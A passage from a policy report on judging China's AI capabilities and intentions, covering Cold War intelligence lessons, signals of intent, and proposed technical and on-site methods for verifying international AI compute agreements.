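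**Secrecy.** An analyst who is right may be unable to prove it. Outsiders can't see all the evidence behind the September advisory on distillation, for example, so they can't tell whether its puzzling claim about GPT-5 was a simple mistake or a sign of a deeper problem. An American president could act alone on secret evidence, for example by tightening export controls. But to accuse China of breaking an agreement, the United States would need to persuade allies, and perhaps China itself, without revealing its sources. Intelligence agencies often use secret evidence to decide where to look, then find public evidence of the same thing. That works for a data centre, which a commercial satellite can photograph, but there may be no public evidence of an unreleased model.

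### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American intelligence overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build intercontinental missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 of them in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

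The analysts had little direct evidence. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights over it ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Analysts filled the gaps with judgements about what Soviet factories could produce and what Soviet leaders would want, so their conclusions varied. In June 1961 the main estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, while the Air Force believed there were more and the Army and Navy believed there were only a few.

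Satellites largely settled the argument. In August 1960, the first successful mission of Corona, a secret American photographic satellite, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the likely areas to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, also reported that the missile programme was much smaller than Soviet leaders claimed. The true number of working launchers was probably about four, and the United States had more.

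The 1958 analysts estimated what the Soviet Union could build, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of what it would build. Estimates of Chinese AI can be misread in the same way, because a chip count does not show that anyone plans the largest training run it would allow. Estimates can also be too low. Analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force, but the two reported surprises about Chinese AI both involved faster progress than expected.

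Corona worked well because missile launchers were large, distinctive and single-purpose. The first Soviet intercontinental missile needed a huge launch pad and a railway line, and analysts knew what to look for because a U-2 had photographed the test site. Once they had counted the launchers, they knew roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union could fire.

A count of data centres doesn't show what the chips are doing or how good the resulting models are. Finished models are also easy to move and copy, since even one with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive.

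Governments also have much less time to correct a mistake than they did in the Cold War. Estimates of Soviet missile numbers took almost four years after Sputnik to become roughly accurate. Chinese models are about six to eight months behind American ones, so if an error lasted even a year, China could catch up without being noticed.

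## Judging intent

Intent means what a government or company plans to do with a capability. People who argue about China's intent in AI often run together four different things:

- a company's aim, such as DeepSeek's wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI);
- the state's policy, such as Beijing's drive to get factories and hospitals to use AI;
- a military plan, for example to use AI to choose targets or break into networks;
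- what China's leaders would do if they had a much more powerful capability, such as a model that could break into most of the world's networks.

Someone has already decided on the first three, so a spy or a leaked document could in principle reveal them. The fourth may not have been decided yet, in which case no intelligence agency could discover it. China's leaders don't know exactly what such a model could do, what the United States would have by then, or whether the two countries would be in a crisis.

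Americans have not settled the question for themselves either. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the American president. In the scenario, intelligence reports said that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants who mainly feared falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. China could not have predicted which group would prevail, even with access to every document in Washington.

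### The dispute over what Beijing wants

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to make a wide range of industries and services more productive, and are not trying to achieve AGI. The best evidence for this view is the government's targets, all of which China could meet without ever having the world's best model. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) says the government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, and *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes the main programme, "AI Plus", as an umbrella strategy for spreading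 AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life.

The opposing view starts from the American threat assessment's judgement that Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* adds that China's system of government lets it fold civilian AI firms directly into military modernisation. It cites DeepSeek, which is now part of the armed forces' efforts to modernise their health care. Health care is weak evidence of a plan to fight with AI, but DeepSeek's role shows that the armed forces can readily use a civilian developer's work. The 343 military AI contracts that Georgetown researchers found in 2021 suggest the same.

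The strongest evidence on this side concerns Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for finding software flaws. According to *China also thinks AI could kill us*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Beijing was asking for a specific frontier capability with an obvious military use, and the request had little to do with productivity.

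The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chan also says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. A country could also try to lead in AI through robots and factories without racing to AGI. The harder disagreement is about what Beijing would do if it believed that AGI was near and would decide the contest with the United States. Policy documents written before it believed this are weak evidence of how it would act then. The Mythos episode suggests that it would react quickly. Chan attributes China's present focus partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so that focus might also change if the shortage ended.

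### What officials and founders say

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always be under human control and objected to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI that both sides of the dispute over China's intent can quote. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen wrote mainly about how hostile forces could use AI against Communist Party rule and critical infrastructure. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* presents the article as a call for international guardrails. But Chen also wrote that whoever can perceive, judge and strike more accurately with algorithms will take the initiative on the battlefield, according to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos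 advierte que la IA*.

Company founders talk about AGI much more openly. The fullest source is a record of a four-hour meeting in May between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. DeepSeek has not confirmed the record (EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*, 2026). Liang reportedly said that the company puts AGI ahead of profit (The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*). In a list of 52 remarks from the meeting, he calls coding agents the priority for now and says that DeepSeek builds its models first for its own use because this is the fastest way to AGI. After coding agents, he expects models that keep learning, then models that develop better models, and only then robots.

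In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Qian says Chinese researchers generally expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, whereas Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. If he is right, Liang's order is unusual, but Liang is not alone. Mint reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, and billions on safety. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms are more serious about AGI than most people believe.

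Founders have reasons to sound ambitious to investors and staff, but these statements still make it hard to argue that nobody in China is trying to build AGI. They are consistent with Chan's claim, which was about policymakers. Chan himself said that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

### Why costly acts reveal more than words

A government would have reason to deny racing to AGI whether or not it was, so a denial is nearly worthless as evidence. An act is better evidence if it would set back a racing government much more than a restrained one, or if it would be hard to reverse. Political scientists call such acts costly signals.

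Suppose an American analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that China is holding back. The other figures are also invented.

| What China does | Chance if it is holding back | Chance if it is racing | Chance it is holding back, given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it is not racing | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Accepts inspectors | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Refuses inspectors | 60% | 96% | 38% |

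Accepting inspectors is evidence that a government is not racing to build AGI, because inspections would expose a secret project but would put only trade secrets at risk for a restrained government. Refusal is much weaker evidence of racing, since a restrained government may also refuse for reasons unrelated to AGI.

Most real acts are harder to interpret than this:

| Act | Reassuring reading | Worrying reading |
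|---|---|---|
| Modest spending | Beijing is not racing | Companies can't get the chips or capital to spend more |
| Pooling chips nationally | More businesses get access to compute | The state is preparing one very large project |
| Secrecy | Companies are protecting trade secrets | The state is hiding a military or frontier project |
| Publishing a model's weights | China is giving up any exclusive advantage | China is winning users while keeping better models private |
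| Accepting inspection | There is nothing to hide | The important work is happening elsewhere |

Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan attributes the gap to both policy and constraint, so the budgets alone can't show how much of it is a choice. When Washington offered to ease the constraint by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing told its companies to hold off. That response is more revealing, because a government that thought the next year would decide everything would probably have bought as many as it could. Beijing's response might well be that of a government preparing for a long contest and unwilling to depend on an American supplier.

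**Chip allocation.** RAND says that China is building a national network to pool computing power across public and private data centres. Whether this is industrial policy or the start of a national AGI project depends on who gets to use the chips. So far there is little sign of concentration. *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a record of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Even SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of 50,000 chips would be under 2%. If Beijing were putting everything into AGI, one would expect a laboratory as successful as DeepSeek to have more, unless the state is backing one that outsiders don't know about. Liang was raising money, however, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

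**Open release.** Nobody can recall published weights, so releasing them is a strong sign that a company does not want exclusive use of that model. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker version while keeping a stronger one for itself (another account of the meeting). But releasing weights may cost DeepSeek little revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that the company earns its money from business customers who pay to use its servers, even though they could download the models for free. ChinaTalk finds Liang's commitment to AGI hard to doubt because he has put so much of his own wealth into it. The releases and the investment are evidence of Liang's intentions, but Beijing could overrule him.

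### A coding model that can find software flaws

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a good test of how much monitoring can reveal about purpose. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* describes it as a general-purpose coding model that became good at finding security flaws through further training. Z.ai said the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

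Suppose American analysts discover that a Chinese company has started a much larger training run for a model of this kind. The company may want to sell a coding assistant, the government may want to repair Chinese software before foreign hackers attack it, or an intelligence service may want new ways into foreign networks. One model could serve all three purposes.

A chip count would show whether the company had enough chips for the run, but all three purposes need the same chips. Knowing who owned the chips would help a little, since ownership by a military institute would make the third purpose more likely. Satellite images would add only the size and location of the site.

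Reports would at least contain a stated purpose. Beijing's required filings mostly concern content, so the company's public statements would probably reveal more about purpose. Z.ai described GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, promised to check open-source projects for flaws, and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive functions. Any company would say something similar. Reporting all 2,436 flaws to the software's maintainers would be better evidence, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once the maintainers have repaired it. Outsiders still could not tell whether Z.ai had withheld others. Chinese rules also require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, so the state may learn of some flaws before anyone has fixed them.

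Model tests would show what a model could do to a network, but not why its developer built it. By Z.ai's own unverified figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but did much worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). This gap doesn't show that Z.ai designed the model for defense, because defenders also write attacks to prove that a flaw is real, and Z.ai may have been further behind in that skill. A more suspicious result would be unusual skill against targets that ordinary customers never deal with, such as the control systems of foreign power grids.

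A human source could report who had asked for the model and what they had said about it, but this might not establish their intent. The officials who wanted a Chinese equivalent of Mythos may have wanted both to protect their own networks and to have the same weapon. Zhou Hongyi, who runs 360, a Chinese security company that sells protection against hackers, said that such a "powerful weapon" "can't remain solely in American hands" (Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*). No source could report whether Beijing would use the model in a future crisis if Beijing hadn't decided.

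### Should planners ignore intent?

Many military planners would conclude that they should prepare for what a rival can do rather than guess what it wants. A rival's leaders can change their minds in a day, and building defences in response would take years. The evidence about intent is also poor, as the coding example shows, and wrongly trusting a rival could be disastrous. For example, an American power grid operator has to repair its software whatever Z.ai intended.

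The reply is that almost every advance in AI could have a military use, so a planner who looks only at capability will see all of them as threats. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, connect this to the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma. A state takes steps to protect itself, a rival that can't tell whether they are defensive assumes the worst, and the rival's response makes the first state less safe. Something like this happened with Mythos. Anthropic restricted the model because it feared misuse, Beijing saw a capability that only Americans had, and Z.ai announced an answer to it. An American planner who ignored intent would count that answer as a hostile advance.

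A simple calculation shows why beliefs about intent matter. Suppose the United States values the possible outcomes as follows:

- both countries hold back: 4 points
- the US races and China holds back: 3 points
- both race: 2 points
- the US holds back and China races: 0 points

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. In the earlier example, China's words raised the analyst's estimate to only 51%, but accepting inspectors raised it to 91%, enough to justify holding back. A planner who assumes the worst sets *p* at zero and always races. If China's planners reason the same way, both countries end up with 2 points when they could have had 4.

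The result depends on the first two values. If the United States would rather win a race than have both sides hold back, as in a strict prisoner's dilemma, racing is its best choice whatever it believes about China. Reassurance would then achieve nothing unless racing carried some penalty.

The contributors to the volume disagree about the remedy. Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and would shorten it by developing AI faster and more openly. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks speed is the danger because it leads companies to neglect safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. That could work for a drone but would be less useful for a model like GLM-5.3, because a software company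 and an intelligence service can use the same weights.

Planning based on capability alone makes most sense for measures that don't threaten anyone, such as repairing software. It is a poor basis for deciding whether to race, because the outcome depends on how the other side responds.

### Whether Americans overestimate China

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. If Americans overestimate China's AI, they could start a race that the facts don't justify.

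Qian argues that Americans overestimate China because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Americans also hear about prominent researchers who move back to China. Yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Qian thinks Americans' anxiety about China is more psychological than factual, and that it leads people to believe whatever evidence confirms it.

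Some of the people who encourage this anxiety profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Scale AI's chief executive took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America "must win the AI war". The company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere.

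Other writers think the concern is justified even if China's models are behind. VandeHei argues that China's lead in electricity, minerals and robots would let it deploy advanced AI faster than the United States if its models caught up. The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. In both known cases where Chinese AI surprised American intelligence agencies, the agencies had underestimated it.

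The evidence favours Qian on the quality of frontier models. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States, a larger gap than American testers find. But Qian's evidence is mostly about how fast China is progressing, and Americans could be wrong about that and still be right about what Beijing wants, or the reverse. Beijing might plan to use its models against American networks even if they were a year behind, or want them mainly for its factories even if they had caught up.

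## Inspections and technical checks inside data centres and laboratories

Chip counts, satellite images and model tests can't show what a Chinese data centre was doing last month. If China agreed to checks, inspectors could enter the building, attach equipment to the chips, question staff and read the developer's records. China would almost certainly demand the same rights, so American companies would have to accept similar checks.

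### Four things to check

The most detailed public plan for such checks is the 2025 working paper by Baker and colleagues, which draws on 18 interviews with experts. It starts with a declaration, in which each side states which large clusters it has and what it used them for. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

1. **The declared uses are accurate.** If a company says that a certain model produced certain answers, it did.
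2. **The declared uses have the required properties.** For example, the model passed an agreed safety test.
3. **Declared clusters have no hidden uses.** The chips did nothing large besides the work that the company reported.
4. **No large undeclared clusters exist.**

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of the four checks. If inspectors could catch 90% of the first three kinds of violation but only 30% of hidden clusters, the government would build a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught.

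The first three checks depend on access. The fourth relies partly on the satellite images and power data described earlier, but consent would help with it too. Inspectors could track a random sample of both Huawei and Nvidia chips from the factory until their owners destroyed them. They would still have to find the chips that China already had when the agreement began.

The plan covers only large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Most of the methods are too imprecise to rule out much smaller projects.

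### Six approaches

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The AI chip records and signs what it runs | Inspectors have to trust the chip |
| Network monitors | Separate devices record data passing between machines | The best versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Sensors and re-running | Meters show how hard the chips work, and a secure cluster repeats a sample of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise, and records can be faked |
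| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A violation may involve few people, or only loyal ones |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other side | Agencies can't easily show their evidence to others |

Each approach could in principle cover all four checks, so a fault in one would not ruin the whole system. The approaches also protect one another. For example, someone who tampered with a chip might need help from engineers and technicians, any of whom could report it.

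### Attestation

Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about what it is or what it has run. It would test a declaration like this:

1. When the chip starts, it loads only approved system software. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The software records which code, model and data the chip uses, and signs the record with a secret key inside the chip.
3. Inspectors check the signatures and make sure that the records cover all the time the chip was running.
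4. They compare the records with the declaration. A training job would appear as a program that changes a model's weights, and a deleted record would leave a gap.

Similar hardware could also protect secrets during a model test. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without showing the data. American evaluators could use this to measure an unreleased Chinese model's hacking ability. They would learn the score without seeing the weights, and the Chinese developer would not see the questions. Britain's AISI has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

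This approach shows more about what a chip did than any other, but it depends entirely on the chip's security, which has a poor record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

The problem is worse between rivals. American inspectors would have to trust chips that Huawei designed and a Chinese factory made, and even Nvidia's chips would be in China's possession. Manufacturers can't repair many hardware faults after selling a chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

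### Network monitors

A separate monitoring device avoids some of these problems because engineers can design it for security alone and add it to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one for every link between a data centre and the outside world. The check would work as follows:

1. The device computes a short fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, and the data centre keeps the originals.
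2. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random.
3. The data centre supplies the matching originals to a separate, secure cluster. Any change to them would produce a different fingerprint.
4. The secure cluster gives the recorded questions to the declared model and checks that the same answers come out.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system, in which the secure cluster is not connected to any outside network. It gives zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative, but only if the technique matures. These prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it.

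A monitor at the edge of the data centre can miss training, because the chips could train a model without sending anything out. Monitors between the chips would detect much more, because chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights during training but not when the model is answering questions. But this traffic runs through some of the most advanced parts of the machine, and manufacturers would have to redesign or modify those parts to fit a monitor. Neither kind of monitor would detect data leaving by a route that inspectors didn't know about, so somebody would also have to search the building.

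Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of analysing it. Inspectors would divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Suppose each group's outside link carried 100 megabits a second:

- Answers to users are short pieces of text. The link could carry about three million tokens a second, probably more than 128 chips could produce with a large model.
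- A full set of adjustments for a model with a trillion weights is two terabytes, which would take 44 hours to send.

Even if the groups exchanged adjustments only once every 500 ten-second steps, as in the earlier example of training spread over several sites, the chips would spend 97% of their time waiting. A single group could still train a small model, but it would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the speed of links between groups would require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would need physical access to make sure nobody added a faster link.

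### Re-running a piece of training

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the code and data used since the last save. It gives the inspectors fingerprints of these files, so it can't change them later.
2. When training is over, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
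3. The developer loads the saved weights from the start of each interval into a secure cluster, with the code and data.
4. The cluster repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer saved. They should match closely, though not always exactly, because tiny rounding differences build up.

Choosing intervals at random lets inspectors check a training run by repeating only a small part of it. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer lied about 50 of them. If the inspectors repeat 60 intervals, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those 50. If the developer lied about only ten, the chance falls below half.

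Both sides have to trust the secure cluster. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and guard its chips, so that they can trust the results, and that the inspected country control everything that leaves the building, so that its secrets stay inside. Researchers still need better tests to detect faked records that pass the comparison even though the developer never did the training they describe.

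### An example: a cluster that only served users

Suppose China declares that a cluster of 20,000 H100s spent six months answering users' questions and trained nothing. At 40% utilisation the cluster could have performed about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so a false declaration could hide a run above the illustrative limit of 10²⁶. (The declaration and the figures below are invented.)

The inspectors can test the first half of the claim by re-running a sample of the recorded answers. If they match, the declared model probably produced them. To test the second half, the inspectors have to account for the rest of the chips' time:

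| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available in six months | 87 million |
| Spent working, according to power sensors | 60 million |
| Needed for the declared answers, judging by the re-run sample | 51 million |
| Unexplained | 9 million |

The chips may have worked less efficiently than the secure cluster did, for example because few users were online at night. But nine million chip-hours is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, almost as much as Epoch's estimate for Qwen3-Max. If the sensors are accurate, these measurements rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the cluster, but not a smaller one.

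Other methods could narrow the gap. If inspectors trusted the chips, attestation would show directly whether any chip had run training code. Inspectors could also use monitors between the chips to look for exchanges of weight adjustments, and question the cluster's operators separately about which jobs were running at particular times.

The pattern of a chip's electricity use may also help inspectors. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a researcher recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included short periods of training hidden inside declared serving, which inspectors would look for. The test used only one chip, so it does not show that a system would work for 20,000, especially if their owner is trying to mislead the sensors.

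The word "users" also needs a definition. The cluster might have generated practice solutions for reinforcement learning, which looks much like answering customers. If it sent the solutions to another site that updated the weights, it would have done much of the computation for training without updating any weights itself. The inspectors would have to find out who had received the answers.

Baker and colleagues expect ambiguous results like the nine million hours and suggest responding in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate further or demand more intrusive checks. After that, they could demand that the cluster be paused or impose a limited penalty.

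### What exists and what is missing

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research before they could be used. They were more hopeful about one version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor next to an AI chip compares what the chip is doing with what its owner declared. They thought engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

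Those two years have passed, and the public projects are still small. Amodo's pilot combines network monitors with re-running on one rack of H200s, and Lucid's test site uses racks of H100 servers. The estimate assumed a serious effort, so this does not prove it wrong. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware methods more generally.

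| Approach | State in 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced versions | Designs that both sides trust, and perhaps new chips |
| Network monitors | Designs and a pilot on one rack | Attack testing, and redesigned parts for monitors between chips |
| Sensors and re-running | Laboratory measurements and the same pilot | Secure clusters, and tests for faked records |
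| Whistleblowers and interviews | Long used in other fields | An agreement, and protection for staff |
| National intelligence | In use now | Better access to Chinese developers |

Monitoring every chip closely would require manufacturers to make millions of sensors. Inspectors could instead use one sensor for each rack of servers, but the measurements would be less precise.

Governments could test some of this equipment before reaching an agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a trial, since checking where an exported chip is and who uses it raises some of the same problems. IFP recommends using the existing US–China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures.

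### Three plans compared

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by Oxford researchers, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess which kinds of agreement governments could verify now and which after five years of serious effort. They conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years. This would require simple monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five years, because armed forces would not reveal how their weapons work.

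These estimates are more reassuring than they first appear, because Harack and colleagues deliberately made worst-case assumptions: that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that the agreement would cover secret military and intelligence work. An agreement limited to commercial laboratories might be ready sooner.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. The treaty would be led by the United States and China, and its main limits are:

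- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites;
- restrictions on research that would make AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify.

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times stricter than the illustrative limit of 10²⁶ and would have stopped DeepSeek-V3. It also explains why the limit on chips is so low. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that stayed within the allowance could hardly break the ban. The same chips could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the rule that runs above that level must be monitored would be much easier to evade.

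MIRI's plan can start with less technology than Harack's because inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips until better equipment was ready. But it also requires a much larger search, since 16 chips cost about $500,000 and fit in an ordinary room. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Their paper, published on 24 November, has both Chinese and Western authors. It discusses how to turn goals for AI into specific, checkable claims, and sorts the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors and interviews fit most easily under oversight, and attestation and re-running under proof. Monitoring equipment built into data centres seems to count as infrastructure.

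Shih and colleagues treat the three approaches as complementary and stress that some are more mature than others. They call for more research and testing, and for talks with public authorities and industry, rather than a particular treaty. The paper shows that some Chinese experts are willing to work on the problem with Western ones, though it doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

Each government could inspect its own companies, but neither could rely on these inspections without some way to check the other's inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that domestic enforcement works and leave this problem open.

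### Resident inspectors

AI Frontiers' plan to place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies could start sooner than plans that need new equipment, because it relies on people instead. The inspectors could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip activity, but could not change anything. The companies already collect most of this information for their own purposes, so giving inspectors access could be as simple as creating new accounts.

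An inspector might begin with the jobs that used the most computing power and ask the people who started them what each job was for. AI systems could search the records for suspicious passages. In the example of the 20,000-chip cluster, an inspector with these powers could look up the unexplained nine million hours in the company's own job list, then compare the list with the sensor readings to check whether anyone had altered it.

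One precedent for on-site inspection is the American nuclear regulator, which has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits leave gaps between them. The paper also cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, which are meant to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

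Inspectors with full access can copy or remember a company's secrets. Even if states can already steal most of these secrets, as AI Frontiers argues, the leading country, for now the United States, has more to lose. Companies could withhold their model weights and most sensitive methods from inspectors, but they might then hide prohibited work in the same place.

**Parallel projects.** Inspectors at DeepSeek or Alibaba would not see a state project with its own staff and chips, and chip records are too imprecise to rule one out. Resident inspectors could notice some clues, such as 50 of a company's best engineers leaving within a month and nobody being willing to say where they had gone.

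Resident inspectors could therefore start work soon after an agreement and would probably be good at checking known companies, but they would be a weak defence against a secret national programme.

A slow start also makes violations harder to catch in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower. If chips keep accumulating during the pause, a country that secretly breaks it can reach the old frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to notice and respond. A secret project with 10,000 H100s would need about nine and a half months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while one with 40,000 would need less than two and a half. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement holds for just under 19 months. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. Inspections that were frequent enough in the first year might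 therefore be too infrequent by the third.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large AI project involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's report on Gemini. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports a violation, assuming each decides independently whether to report.

| People who know | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
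|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A violation on the scale of GPT-4 would be hard to keep secret if staff felt even slightly free to speak. A Chinese government project could prevent leaks both by telling fewer people and by frightening those who knew. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to American inspectors might be prosecuted for revealing state secrets, and the engineer's family could suffer too.

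An agreement could make whistleblowing less dangerous. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly hold private meetings with all the relevant staff, so that attending one would not mark anyone as an informer. Staff could also confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, so that they could report false ones. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) adds asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects. Each of these measures would need Beijing's cooperation or the engineer's willingness to leave China for good.

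Inspectors could interview staff without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could ask 30 people the same narrow questions about a cluster and compare the answers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. But a small group could rehearse its answers, and scientific evidence does not show that lie detectors are reliable.

Both methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need only a few managers and technicians.

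### Why research is harder to check than training

MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms can let a permitted training run produce a model as capable as one from a forbidden run. Scher examines how governments might verify compliance with the research restrictions and is uncertain how easy that would be.

A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, but an experiment may need only a few. Scher cites research that found developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s draw about 11 kW, roughly as much as four electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty would allow such a cluster outside monitored sites, since its limit is 16 H100-equivalents.

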